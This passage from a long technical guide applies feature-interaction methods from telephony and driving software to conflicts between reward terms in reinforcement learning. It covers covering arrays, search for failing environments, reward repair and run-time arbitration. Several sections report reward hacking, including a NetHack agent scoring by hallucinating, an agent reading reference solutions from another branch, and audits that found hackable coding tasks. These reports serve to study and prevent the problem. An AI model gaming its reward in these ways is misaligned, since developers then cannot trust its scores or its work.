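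The combination rule also affected which interactions the team found. Call forwarding interacts in two ways with a feature that displays the caller's number. The team found both interactions when it used a rule without priorities, but only one when it gave forwarding priority, because forwarding then hid the display feature's output. A gate could hide a conflict between reward terms in the same way, and the conflict would return if the designer later removed the gate.

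Du Bousquet then tried a model checker on 12 of the pairs. It ran out of time or memory on 4 of them and found only 6 of the 12 interactions that Lutess had found. For the simplest pairs it could prove that the properties always held, which testing can't do. But it also reported one false property as proven, because the team had described the users' behaviour too restrictively.

The Second Feature Interaction Contest, held in 2000, also began with ten features and later added call transfer and group ringing. This time the organisers encouraged entrants to look for interactions among three features as well as two. *Results of the Second Feature Interaction Contest (Analysis)* (Kolberg, Magill and colleagues, 2000) summarised the entries.

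### Six runs for ten terms

Another way to save work is to keep every pair but test many pairs in the same run. In t-way testing, an engineer chooses a set of configurations, called a covering array, in which every combination of settings for any t features appears at least once. For t = 2, each pair of reward terms has to appear with both on, with both off, and with each on while the other is off.

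Six configurations are enough for ten terms, here labelled A to J:

| Configuration | Terms switched on |
|---|---|
| 1 | all ten |
| 2 | A, B, C, D |
| 3 | A, E, F, G |
| 4 | B, E, H, I |
| 5 | C, F, H, J |
| 6 | D, G, I, J |

Configuration 1 has every term switched on. Each term is also on in exactly two of the other five configurations, and no two terms are on in the same two. So for any pair, at least one configuration has only the first term on, and at least one has only the second. At most four of those five configurations have either term on, so at least one has both off.

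Mathematicians proved in the 1970s that six configurations can cover every on/off setting of every pair of terms for at most ten terms, and that five configurations can do so for at most four. With ten terms and five seeds per configuration, the designer needs 30 training runs instead of the 5,120 needed to train every combination. Twelve configurations are enough to cover every setting of every three of the ten terms.

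The designer should leave the main task term on throughout and vary ten others. Otherwise some of the configurations might contain only penalties.

Configurations with a term switched off are useful too. In *TIER*'s tool-use experiment, the model exploited the reward for successful execution only after the researchers removed another component. A covering array would test for this kind of failure because it includes a configuration with the execution reward on and the other component off.

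A covering array can reveal a fault without showing which pair caused it. Suppose A and B break a property whenever both are on, so configurations 1 and 2 fail and the others pass. No passing configuration contains any two of A, B, C and D, so all six pairs among them are suspects, and so are the five larger groups. If A and J cause the fault instead, only configuration 1 fails, which leaves 15 suspect pairs and many larger groups. The designer then has to train more combinations to find the cause. Trained policies also rarely pass or fail as clearly as telephone calls do, so an unlucky seed can look like a fault.

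### How many features a failure involves

Testing pairs is worthwhile only if few failures depend on three or more features. In 2004, Richard Kuhn of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and two colleagues published an analysis of failures in several kinds of software. Most depended on one or two conditions, and none depended on more than six.

Apel, Kolesnikov and colleagues, in *Exploring Feature Interactions in the Wild* (2013), looked for a different kind of interaction in each of four programs:

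| Program | What counted as an interaction |
|---|---|
| Linux, an operating system kernel | code that the compiler includes only for certain combinations of options |
| BusyBox, a set of Unix utilities | a call between functions that occurs only when certain features are selected |
| GCC, a compiler | a reported fault that needs certain settings together |
| Apache, a web server | a combination whose performance differs from the sum of its features' separate effects |

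All four programs had interactions among three or more features, and some code in Linux depended on more than 30 options. Apel and colleagues concluded that testing only pairs may rest on a false assumption. But the largest interactions were internal to the code, and those that affected a program's visible behavior, as in GCC and Apache, rarely involved many features. The results are preliminary, and they don't give a general rate because each program was measured differently.

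Failures that need three terms may be more common in rewards, because two penalties can together outweigh a task reward that is larger than either penalty. Configuration 1 would reveal such a failure because it is the full reward the designer intends to use. The configurations with fewer terms mainly help the designer find the cause and anticipate failures that would appear if they dropped a term.

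### Four runs for one pair

Once the designer suspects a particular pair, A and B, four combinations are enough to measure the interaction. If m is the average score on some outcome, the interaction is

m(both) − m(A) − m(B) + m(neither)

This compares the effect of adding B when A is present, m(both) − m(A), with its effect when A is absent, m(B) − m(neither). If the difference is zero, B has the same effect either way. "Neither" usually means the rest of the reward without A and B, since an agent with no reward has nothing to learn from.

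In the NetHack study, the agents trained on only one reward never found the oracle, and the agent trained on both recorded a success in about 30% of games. An agent trained on neither would presumably also score 0, so the interaction is 30 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 30 percentage points. This large interaction doesn't show that combining the rewards worked, because the agent trained on both earned its successes by hallucinating. If m were the share of games in which the agent really reached the oracle, all four scores and the interaction would be about 0.

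The courier robot shows another limitation. Suppose that it stays put whenever its reward gives it no reason to move:

| Building | Outcome | Neither | T | P | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | parcels delivered | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Training | people passed | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Second | parcels delivered | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Second | people passed | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
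| Third | parcels delivered | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | people passed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the training building, the designer wants the interaction of −2, because P stops the robot from passing people on its way to a delivery. In the third building both interactions are zero, yet the robot breaks P's property, because P is too weak there to change the route. A zero can therefore mean a penalty has failed, so the designer has to check the scores themselves against the properties.

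Interactions are also harder to measure than simple differences, because the random errors of four averages add up. Suppose scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the designer trains five seeds of each combination. The standard error is then 2.2 points for each average and 4.5 for the interaction, so an interaction smaller than about 9 points would be hard to distinguish from chance. To halve that threshold, the designer would need 20 seeds of each combination, or 80 runs for a single pair of reward terms.

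### A control for adding anything at all

Any change after the designer adds B might come from what B rewards, or simply from having one more term. An experiment on coding agents, language models that write and edit software, separated two such explanations. These agents can load "skills", which are folders of instructions for particular jobs. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *One Skill Too Many*, studied what happens when an agent has two skills for the same job. They tested 312 pairs on three Claude models, with 5,166 runs in seven configurations. Four of the configurations would also suit a study of reward terms:

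- only skill A
- only skill B, which does the same job
- both A and B
- A with an unrelated skill, C

Before any runs, the researchers listed requirements from each skill that a competent model wouldn't usually meet without that skill. For example, one skill for saving a handoff note forbids the agent from committing its changes to the project's version history. The researchers scored each run by how many of skill A's top three applicable requirements the agent met, and separately recorded whether it completed the task.

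With A alone, agents met 57.3% of these requirements. Adding B lowered this by 2.6 points, while adding C lowered it by 0.2. For requirements that A had and B lacked, adding B lowered the rate by 5.6 points. Adding B also reduced the share of runs that used A by 19.9 points, compared with 5.9 for C, so most of that drop came from B's similarity to A rather than from simply having another skill. Adding B didn't lower task completion, so measuring completion alone would have shown no harm.

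A reward designer needs a control like C because an extra term can change the size and spread of the total reward. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the totals, so a term that varies a lot weakens the signal from all the others, whatever it measures. The control could be a term that gives random rewards with the same average and spread as B. If A's property suffers as much with this random term as with B, the designer should check B's scale before attributing the harm to what B rewards.

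The study didn't test agents with neither skill, so its figures don't give the full interaction. Using 54.7% for both skills, the interaction is 54.7 − 57.3 − 46.3 + m(neither), or m(neither) − 48.9. This is negative unless an agent with no skill would meet at least 48.9% of A's requirements, which is more than agents met with B alone. Some of the negative interaction would be harmless, since A and B share some requirements and an agent can't meet the same one twice.

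Yan and colleagues mostly ran each model once per pair and configuration. When they repeated 512 of these combinations, runs of the same combination agreed on whether the agent used A in 88.9% of comparisons. Few repeats were enough for them because they wanted an average over hundreds of pairs. A designer who cares about one pair of reward terms needs more seeds.

### Results that depend on the training set-up

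Even a careful comparison may hold only for the algorithm and settings the designer used. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and its true score is the number of steps it spends not hungry. A reward function is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

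The researchers trained agents with 5,196 such reward functions and ranked the functions by the agents' true scores. They then changed one setting, trained again and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Tau was between 0.04 and 0.12 when they changed the discount factor, which sets how much the agent values later rewards, and 0.11 when they changed the learning rate. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.11 means that two reward functions chosen at random keep their order about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

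The researchers compared four learning algorithms on a smaller set of 107 reward functions. The correlation was highest for PPO and A2C, at 0.25, and was between −0.08 and 0.13 for the other five pairs.

Some of this reshuffling may be noise, because each ranking used only ten training runs per reward function, and functions with similar scores can swap ranks by chance. But the researchers repeated the most extreme cases many more times. Over 1,000 runs, one reward function had an average true score between about 5,000 and 20,000 with a discount factor of 0.99, and between about 87,000 and 102,000 with 0.8. This evidence comes from one simple task, and the four numbers aren't a weighted sum of separate terms, but Lu and Jiang found a similar dependence on the model being trained.

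Booth and colleagues also observed how 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning designed rewards for this task. Of the 22 who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 had earlier tried one that, with at least one of three standard algorithms, did much better than the one they submitted, so they had in effect fitted the reward to their own set-up.

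Many participants also judged each of the four situations separately. One gave a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. The agent earns the most under this reward by staying at the water and drinking forever, even though the order seems sensible, because it collects 0.3 at every step and avoids the risk of getting thirsty on the way to the food. Overall, 53% of participants submitted a reward that failed when food and water were in opposite corners.

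A designer can save money by screening combinations on a small model or with a fast algorithm, but the ranking may not hold for the final system. The designer should therefore choose which terms to keep from runs that use the final set-up. If the model, the algorithm or an important setting later changes, it is worth repeating at least the four-run comparison for the pairs that mattered most.

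## Searching for environments in which the terms collide, and repairing the reward

Switching terms on and off shows how they affect one another in the training environments. The courier robot, with its terms T for quick delivery and P for keeping clear of people, behaves well in its training building but fails in two others. To find buildings where it fails, a designer can keep the reward fixed and vary the environment. Car engineers have tried this kind of search on industrial software.

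### Four features, one pedestrian and some fog

Ben Abdessalem and colleagues worked with the company IEE on two versions of a self-driving system. Both had the same four features:

- cruise control, which follows the car ahead at a safe distance
- traffic sign recognition, which obeys stop signs and speed limits
- pedestrian protection, which brakes for people
- emergency braking, which brakes for other obstacles

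All four can brake and accelerate, and the first two can also steer. At every time step, an integration component uses a long set of conditional rules to decide which feature's command to carry out. The two versions had different rules.

Such rules are hard to write because the right choice depends on the surroundings. Suppose a traffic light is about to turn red and the car ahead speeds up to get through. Cruise control commands acceleration and sign recognition commands braking. Engineers might give braking priority if the car can stop safely, but whether it can depends on its speed, the car behind, the road and the weather.

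The researchers connected the software to PreScan, a physics simulator. Each test puts the car behind another car, with a pedestrian about to cross and one traffic sign ahead. The inputs are the starting positions and speeds of both cars, the pedestrian's position, speed and direction, the sign's position, and one of ten levels of fog. They chose fog because it affected the car's ability to detect objects more than rain or snow did.

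### Three distances to a failure

Most tests end without an accident, so the search needs to know how close each one came. The researchers' program, FITEST, measures three distances:

- **Branch distance:** how far the test was from activating a particular branch of the integration rules.
- **Unsafe overriding distance:** how far the integration component was from replacing a feature's command with a less safe one. For example, pedestrian protection orders 80% braking and the component passes on 40%.
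- **Failure distance:** how far the car was from violating a safety requirement, such as its distance from the pedestrian.

Each of the five requirements has one feature responsible for it. The overriding distance helps separate interactions from ordinary bugs. If the car hits a pedestrian while the component is carrying out pedestrian protection's commands, the fault is probably in that feature.

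FITEST scales each distance x to x/(x + 1), which is always below 1. It then scores every pairing of a branch with a requirement at each time step:

| Situation | Score |
|---|---|
| The branch is not active | branch distance + 2 |
| The branch is active, without an unsafe override | overriding distance + 1 |
| The branch is active, with an unsafe override | failure distance |

A test's score for a pairing is its lowest score at any step, and zero means that all three things happened together. If the component overrides pedestrian protection while the car is 4 metres from the pedestrian, the score is 4/5 = 0.8. If a second test brings that distance down to 1 metre, its score is 0.5, so the search keeps the second test and alters it further.

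FITEST searches with a genetic algorithm, which starts with varied random tests, mixes and alters their inputs, and keeps the test with the lowest score for each pairing. Once a test reaches zero, FITEST stores it and stops searching on that pairing. Keeping few tests saves time, because one simulation can take minutes. The algorithm that FITEST is based on needed more than a day for ten rounds with its usual 50 tests.

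The researchers ran each search for 12 hours and repeated it 20 times. They counted a failure only if the car violated a requirement with all the features on, but not when they reran the same test with only the responsible feature. The average numbers of failures were:

| What guided the search | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Branch distance | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Branch and failure distances | 2.1 | 2.8 |
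| All three distances | 5.9 | 7.2 |

Every search activated every branch of the rules, so an engineer who measured only coverage would have thought the first search was as thorough as the third.

The rerun with a single feature was necessary because the overriding distance, as published, is also zero when the component passes on a feature's command unchanged. A score of zero therefore doesn't prove that an override occurred.

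The researchers then picked four failures at random and showed them to IEE's engineers. The engineers agreed that all four came from interactions, said they hadn't known about them, and saw how to change the rules to prevent them. This is good evidence that the search finds real faults, although it covers only four failures at one company.

### Repairing the rules automatically

In a follow-up, *Automated Repair of Feature Interaction Failures in Automated Driving Systems*, Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2020) introduced ARIEL, a program that corrects integration rules. They tested it on two systems with the same four features and 204 rules each. The order of the rules matters because an earlier rule can keep a later one from taking effect. In one failure, the car followed a faster car past a sign with a speed limit of 50 and didn't slow down, because the cruise control rule came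 before the sign rule. ARIEL swapped the two rules and changed the distance at which the sign rule applies, so that the car slowed in time.

ARIEL works as follows:

1. It finds the rules that were active when each test failed, and treats those behind the most severe failures as the most suspicious.
2. It picks a suspicious condition and changes a threshold, a comparison, an arithmetic operation or the order of the rules. Sometimes it makes several changes at once.
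3. It runs all the tests again and records the worst remaining violation of each requirement.
4. It stores the new version unless a stored one is better on some requirement and worse on none.
5. It picks a stored version at random and starts again, until one version passes every test.

Storing partial repairs lets ARIEL build on them. It keeps a version that fixes the speeding but not a collision, and a later change to that version may fix the collision too.

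The first system came with nine tests, four of which failed, and the second with seven, two of which failed. ARIEL repaired both systems in all 20 attempts, taking 5 hours on average for the first and 11 for the second. Running all the tests once took 20 minutes for the first system and 30 for the second, so ARIEL had time to try only about 15 versions of the first and 22 of the second. A random search that also made several changes at once repaired the first system in 12 of 20 attempts and the second in 5, within a 16-hour limit. Standard genetic programming never repaired either system; it tests ten versions in each round, and no attempt got past the second round.

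When asked for their own repairs, the engineers nearly always proposed adding a rule. They preferred ARIEL's repairs, though, because long lists of rules are hard to maintain, and they said nobody could have worked out ARIEL's changes by hand. But ARIEL can't add a rule, so it can't repair a failure caused by a missing one. Rules that pass nine tests may still fail a tenth, so engineers should search for new failures after every repair.

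### A search for conflicts between reward terms

Reward terms don't issue commands, so a designer has to define an override differently. One possibility is to say that a term is overridden when it favours one option over another but the other terms reverse that ranking in the total. Many such overrides are intentional, so the search should look for those that also break a property, as FITEST does:

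1. Record each term's contribution to the total separately.
2. List what can vary between environments, with a realistic range for each item.
3. For each property, take the highest total among the options that satisfy it and subtract the highest total among the options that break it. Call the result the margin.
4. Change the environment in small steps that lower one of the margins. When a margin falls below zero, the reward favours breaking that property.
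5. Check that the overridden term keeps its property when used alone, as the FITEST researchers did with single features.

For the courier robot, let D again be the length of the detour in minutes and k the number of people on the direct route, which is at least 1. If the direct route takes 5 minutes, the margins are:

safety margin = max(10 − D, 0) − (5 − 3k)

delivery margin = max(10 − D, 5 − 3k)

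A search that starts from the training building could visit these environments:

| Detour (minutes) | People on direct route | Safety margin | Delivery margin | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (training) | 2 | 3 | 2 | Detour |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Direct or detour |
| 9 | 1 | −1 | 2 | Direct |
| 9 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Detour |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Detour or stay |
| 11 | 2 | 1 | −1 | Stay |

Removing one person and making the detour one minute longer is enough to produce the first failure. T then favours the direct route by 4 points and P favours the detour by only 3, so T overrides P. With two people and an 11-minute detour, P overrides T instead, because T favours the direct route by 5 points and P favours the detour by 6.

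With one person on the direct route, the robot switches from the detour to the direct route at D = 8. With two or more, it switches from the detour to staying put at D = 10. The robot therefore passes somebody closely only when exactly one person is in the way. A designer who tested only crowded buildings, perhaps expecting them to be the hardest test of whether the robot keeps clear of people, would miss the fault.

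These margins test only the reward. The designer can test a trained policy by running it in the same environments and checking the properties directly.

A walking robot has too many options to list, but the designer can compare the total reward for walking with the total for standing still. In the earlier illustration with *CARO*'s weights, walking scored 0.78 and standing scored 0.02, so standing scores higher once the walking robot averages more than 0.76 counted collisions per step. Without training a new policy, the designer could add rubble to the simulator until an existing one collides that often. This would show only that standing beats that policy's way of walking, since a more careful gait might still outscore standing.

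### Asking the designer about unclear cases

Unlike the search above, the method in *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) doesn't need written properties. It treats the designer's weights as evidence about the right weights, but only for the environments the designer has looked at. A program keeps a large set of candidate weights and assigns higher probability to those under which the designer's choice produces good behaviour in these environments. It then proposes the new environment expected to narrow down the candidates most, and the designer revises the weights.

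The designer chose a penalty of 3 per person, but any penalty above 1.5 leads to the detour in the courier robot's training building, so the robot's behavior there gives little evidence about whether 2 or 6 would be better. A building with a 9-minute detour and one person on the direct route is more informative, because the robot takes the direct route if the penalty is below 4 and the detour if it is above 4. When the designer sees the robot pass somebody, they can raise the penalty.

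He and Dragan tested the method on a simplified driving task, in which a car changes lanes among other cars and obstacles. The reward is a weighted sum of six terms. In experiments with simulated designers and with robotics experts, the car's behaviour in new environments improved faster with the method.

The method assumes that some choice of weights gives the right behaviour everywhere. This is false for the courier robot when the detour takes more than 10 minutes, though seeing the robot stay put in such a building would at least alert the designer to the problem with T.

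### Adversarial environments during training

Another approach is to search for difficult environments while the agent is still learning. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) provides the most thorough recent evidence for this, but it concerns agents that learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In one task, a mouse gets a reward for finding cheese in a maze. The cheese is nearly always in the top left corner, so the mouse may learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese.

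The method uses regret, which is the difference between the best possible score in an environment and the agent's score there. A program called the adversary looks for mazes with high regret and trains the agent on them more often. If the mouse ignores the cheese, its regret is high in mazes where the cheese is not where the mouse goes, so those mazes become more common in training.

Two theorems explain why training on mazes chosen by an adversary should help. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and training stops once the agent's average is within 0.02 of the best possible. If only 1% of the mazes have the cheese outside the corner, an agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so ordinary training may stop with an agent that does this. If training instead keeps the agent's regret within 0.02 even when an adversary chooses the mazes, the agent must score within 0.02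 of the best possible on any mixture of those mazes, including one in which the cheese is never in the corner.

Experiments in three small grid worlds mostly agreed with the theory. With randomly chosen mazes, the agent learned the right goal in two of the tasks only when about 10% of the mazes distinguished it from the wrong goal. In the third task, 1% was enough. In the cheese-in-the-corner task, every adversarial method succeeded at 1%. The strongest adversary, which could edit mazes and calculate regret exactly, succeeded in all three tasks even when 0.001% of the mazes distinguished the two goals.

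Exact regret is rarely available in practice, so the researchers also estimated it from the agent's highest score so far in each maze. In a task with keys and chests, the agent seldom scored well by chance in the informative mazes, so their estimated regret was low and the adversary seldom chose them. One adversarial method then did worse than choosing mazes at random.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is correct in the rare environments, but acknowledge that it might not be. If the reward is flawed, their method can reinforce the flaw. In the courier robot's third building, the direct route past one person scores 2, the highest possible score, so a robot that takes it has no regret. A robot that has memorised the detour scores −2 and has a regret of 4. The adversary would therefore choose this building and train the robot to walk past the person instead of taking the detour.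 A designer should therefore search for flaws in the reward before using regret to train the policy.

### Searching for loopholes in tasks for language models

Developers of language models now use agents to look for loopholes in training tasks. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes agents repeatedly trying to hack each environment before training, so that the developers can clean up the faulty ones. During training, a grader also sets the reward to zero for any attempt it confirms as a hack. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts, but the grader may have missed others.

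These loopholes are common. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites an audit, run by hacker, fixer and solver agents, that found about one in six computer-terminal tasks hackable (323 of 1,968). It also cites a similar method that cut the success rate of Claude Opus 5's attacks on one set of tasks from 69.9% to 12.1%.

Searching before training doesn't find every problem. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes an advance audit of its environments but says "the real test came during training", as the agents grew more capable. Over the run, the developers made 305 fixes across 114 collections of environments. In one coding environment, the agent could read reference solutions on another branch of the project's version history.

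*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) measures hacking more reliably by planting known loopholes in an environment, so that a program can determine for certain whether an agent has used one. A designer could also use planted loopholes to estimate how many hacks an audit misses.

All of this work looks for flaws like the faulty check in NetHack. It would probably not flag the courier robot that walks past somebody, because that robot is only following the designer's exchange rate.

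### Repairing a reward from comparisons

Once a search has found a failure, the designer has to change the reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes a method, PBRR, that learns the change from people's judgements. It keeps the original reward and adds a correction g, computed by a neural network:

repaired reward = original reward + g

Each round has four steps:

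1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Run this policy and a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers.
3. Show people pairs of runs, one from each policy, and ask which run is better.
4. Fit g to all the answers so far, then start again.

Many corrections would fit the same answers. PBRR is biased towards those that leave the reward unchanged where it already ranked the two runs correctly. Where the ranking was wrong, it tends to lower the reward for the worse run rather than raise it for the better one. The reasoning is that flawed rewards are usually too high for some behaviour, such as a trick the designer didn't foresee.

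In the courier robot's third building, the direct route scores 2, staying put scores 0 and the detour scores −2. Suppose the reference policy always takes the detour. People prefer the detour to the direct route, so in an idealised version of PBRR the correction lowers the direct route's score below −2. The robot now stays put. People prefer the detour to that as well, so the correction lowers the score for staying put below −2, and the robot then takes the detour.

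The outcome depends on the reference policy. If the reference always stays put, people prefer it to a policy that walks past somebody, and the robot learns to stay put as well. Both policies then do the same thing, so comparing them gives no new information and the robot never tries the detour. The paper gives a similar example in which PBRR settles on a policy that is better than the reference but not the best.

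PBRR's guarantee reflects this. If the policy is the same in two consecutive rounds, it does at least as well as the reference policy under the true reward. The proof assumes that people make no errors, that they judge a run by how far its choices fall short of the best ones, and that they compare every pair of runs the two policies could produce. It also assumes that training finds the best policy for each reward. The experiments don't fully meet these conditions, since the comparisons they use include random errors. Another theorem limits the total loss during learning, but it applies to a version of PBRR with extra exploration, which the experiments didn't use.

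The researchers tested PBRR on four tasks with flawed rewards:

| Task | Flaw in the reward | Resulting behaviour | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic rules | omits the political cost of lockdowns | strict lockdowns even when infections are low | 6,241 |
| Insulin doses | puts the cost of treatment first | low costs but poor health | 1,521 |
| Motorway traffic | measures average speed | self-driving cars block the slip road to keep the motorway fast | 361 |
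| Watering tomatoes | counts tomatoes that only look watered | the agent stays at a sprinkler that makes them look watered | 361 |

PBRR beat the reference policy on all four tasks. On three of them, after two rounds of repair, it also beat every alternative, including methods that learned a whole reward from comparisons. On the traffic task, it tied with one of these.

A program generated the answers from the true reward, so no people took part. Thousands of comparisons per round would be expensive to collect from experts, and real answers might contain more errors. On the tomato task, PBRR got worse when the researchers doubled the noise, so that a comparison answered correctly 90% of the time would be answered correctly 75% of the time. On the insulin task, when the researchers trained a new policy on the repaired reward for much longer than they had during the repair, its performance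 eventually fell. A designer should therefore keep to the amount of training used in the repair, or repeat the repair with more training.

### What the searches cost

Testing a fixed policy takes much less time than training a new one. Suppose a simulation takes 3 minutes and a training run takes 6 hours. In 12 hours, a designer could test one policy in 240 environments or train two new policies. ARIEL could try a new version of the rules every 20 or 30 minutes because changed rules take effect at once, whereas PBRR has to train a new policy in every round.

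Recording each term separately makes some of this training unnecessary. If the designer doubles the penalty for passing people, a program can recalculate the totals of old runs in seconds. In the third building, the direct route would then score −1, the detour −2 and staying put 0. The robot would stop delivering, so the designer can reject this change without training. A change that passes this check still needs a training run, because the new policy may do something that didn't happen in any old run.

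A search can also find only what its simulator includes. FITEST's tests have one pedestrian, so they can't reveal a conflict that needs two. Adding detail makes the search larger, since each new item with ten possible values multiplies the number of environments by ten. Ranges that are too narrow can also hide failures. The courier search would have found none if the designer had assumed that no detour takes longer than 7 minutes. He and Dragan likewise say their method works best when the simulated environments include everything the robot will meet in use.

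## Handling conflicts after training, in environments nobody foresaw

Telephone engineers couldn't find every conflict before deployment either, because features from rival companies might first meet during a customer's call. Some therefore built systems that detect and resolve conflicts during the call. A reward designer could use a similar system for a robot that enters an unfamiliar building, but a trained policy has no separate features for the system to manage.

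### Catching a conflict during a call

Calder and colleagues describe two kinds of run-time control. In one, a program called a feature manager watches the messages in the network and decides which feature may act. In the other, the features negotiate with each other.

The simplest feature managers look up each pair of features in a table that engineers prepare in advance. A hundred features form 4,950 pairs, and engineers have to extend the table whenever a company adds a feature. Marples and Magill's feature manager instead treats any event that more than one feature tries to handle as an interaction, such as when call waiting and call forwarding both respond to a call to Ben's busy line. It then tries out possible responses, undoing them ("rollback") before it makes one permanent ("commit").

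This approach detects conflicts between features it has no information about, but it gives little basis for choosing which feature should take priority. Calder and colleagues describe the choice as a simple order of precedence. The thesis *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions in Evolving Telecommunications Systems* adds an automatic method and calls the original one "essentially manual". Calder and colleagues report that systems with advance information about the features found the best resolutions.

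Tsang and Magill collected that information automatically. They ran each feature by itself in a closed test network and recorded its behaviour as a "signature". During live calls, the feature manager used these signatures to detect and resolve conflicts. This also works for old, undocumented software, because engineers can record the whole system as if it were one feature.

In negotiation, a program called an agent represents each feature and exchanges proposals with the others. Suppose Ann, whose line blocks calls to Carl, calls Ben while he is busy. Ben's agent proposes forwarding her to Carl, with voice mail as its second choice. Ann's agent rejects Carl but accepts voice mail, so both features get an acceptable result. Griffeth and Velthuijsen considered three arrangements: the agents negotiate directly, a negotiator suggests compromises based on past cases, or an arbitrator decides alone.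 Amer, Karmouch and colleagues, working with the telephone company Mitel, had agents rate each goal from 0 to 100 and adjust their ratings as the call progressed. If a conflict remained, the system carried out the event with the highest rating.

### Ending the call

Many run-time systems resolved a conflict by ending the call. Calder and colleagues defend this choice because a single call is very cheap, so losing it at most annoys the people affected. A program that looks for a better resolution may take too much computing time, and its answer may still confuse them. The argument is weaker for an emergency call, but most calls can be made again a minute later.

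Calder and colleagues' review found only two industrial implementations of run-time methods: Touring Machine, an experimental platform with no conclusive report of success, and Mitel's MediaPath, a commercial product whose agents negotiated by writing to a shared data space. They say they can only speculate about why so few companies adopted these methods. Engineers may have been able to handle the conflicts they met at design time, and the necessary changes to the network may have cost too much. Negotiation also required features to communicate with each other, which existing networks made very difficult, and run-time methods added work to a system that had to respond in real time.

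### Choosing the safer command in a car

Ending a call has no good equivalent in a moving car, so later researchers looked for ways to choose between conflicting commands. In *Property-Driven Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions*, Raghavan, Watanabe and colleagues (2018) describe a program that predicts the result of each feature's command in the current situation, then carries out the command that comes closest to satisfying a property of the whole car.

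They write properties in signal temporal logic, which extends the temporal logic used for the mine pump with measured quantities and time limits. It gives each property a score, called its robustness, that measures how far the system is from breaking it. If a drone must fly above 5 metres, flying at 10 metres gives a robustness of 5 and flying at 3 metres gives −2. For a property that must hold throughout a period, the score is the lowest robustness at any moment in that period.

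In one example, a car is travelling at 60 km/h, 12 metres behind another at 50 km/h. At these speeds they would collide in about 4.3 seconds. The property requires that if this time falls below 5 seconds, it rises above 5 again within three steps. Cruise control wants to accelerate slightly, and speed limit control wants to slow down. The program predicts the time to collision at the next four steps:

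| Command | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.19 | 2.10 | 1.05 | 0.03 | 3.19 − 5 = −1.81 |
| Speed limit control | 4.06 | 3.91 | 3.99 | 4.59 | 4.59 − 5 = −0.41 |

Neither command satisfies the property, but slowing down comes closer, so the program picks it. It repeats the comparison as the traffic changes.

Raghavan and colleagues compared the property-driven program with a fixed "slower is safer" rule, which always applies the lower acceleration. In a simulation with three cars in one lane, the fixed rule kept the middle car slow while the car behind sped up and hit it after about 45 seconds. The property-driven program alternated between the two features and avoided a collision. In another simulation, the cars crashed under both methods, but the property-driven program delayed the first collision from 17.5 seconds to just after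 20 seconds.

The outcome is only as good as the property, which in these tests covered the time to collision but not the speed limit. The program therefore sometimes let the car accelerate while speed limit control was commanding it to slow down. That may be right when another car is about to hit it from behind, but somebody has to decide that breaking the law is acceptable in that case. The predictions also relied on the other cars transmitting their speeds, and assumed that each command would stay constant.

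### Letting both features give up a little

Picking one command still leaves the other feature with nothing. Chu and colleagues instead weaken the features' requirements just enough for them to be compatible. Their example is a drone that carries an organ to a hospital. One feature keeps it flying fast enough to arrive on time, and another makes it land when the battery runs low. The landing requirement and its weakest permitted version are:

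| Version | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Original | □[0,1] (battery < 40% → ◇[0,1] landing) |
| Weakest permitted | □[0,1] (battery < 20% → ◇[0,1] landing) |

The numbers in square brackets give the period that each symbol covers. Under the original requirement, if the battery is below 40% at any moment during the next time unit, the drone must be landing within one time unit after that. At 30% charge, this conflicts with the delivery requirement. Lowering the threshold to 30% lets the drone keep flying, and the program can lower it further as the battery drains, but never below 20%. The researchers didn't allow the program to weaken the delivery requirement.

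At each conflict, a solver looks for the smallest total weakening of the requirements and a sequence of actions that satisfies the weakened versions. If it can't find both within the permitted limits, the drone carries out one of the original commands.

The researchers simulated the organ drone and a surveillance drone that had to avoid both the edge of its map and another drone chasing it. For each drone, they ran 25 random scenarios four times each, twice with weakening and twice with a fixed priority. Weakening gave both drones a higher average robustness across their two features. The organ drone's average was negative with either method because the drone can't land and keep flying at once, but its requirements were violated by less with weakening.

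This comparison favours weakening, because the average treats both features as equally important and the solver minimises a closely related quantity. The worst-case results were mixed. The organ drone always met the weakest permitted landing requirement with weakening, but not with priorities. The surveillance drone sometimes ended up where it couldn't avoid crossing the boundary. The lowest robustness of its boundary requirement was −22.26 with weakening and −46.26 with priorities. Chu and colleagues had expected weakening to guarantee the minimum requirements more reliably, but report that the results don't support this. They recommend a fixed priority for a critical function such as emergency braking.

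The solver took 0.28 seconds on average, and the drone's control loop allowed 0.5. A larger system might need more time than it has.

### What remains of a reward term after training

These methods need at least two commands or two requirements to compare. A courier robot trained on T + P has a single policy that issues one command at a time, so a run-time program has nothing to arbitrate unless the designer keeps something besides that policy.

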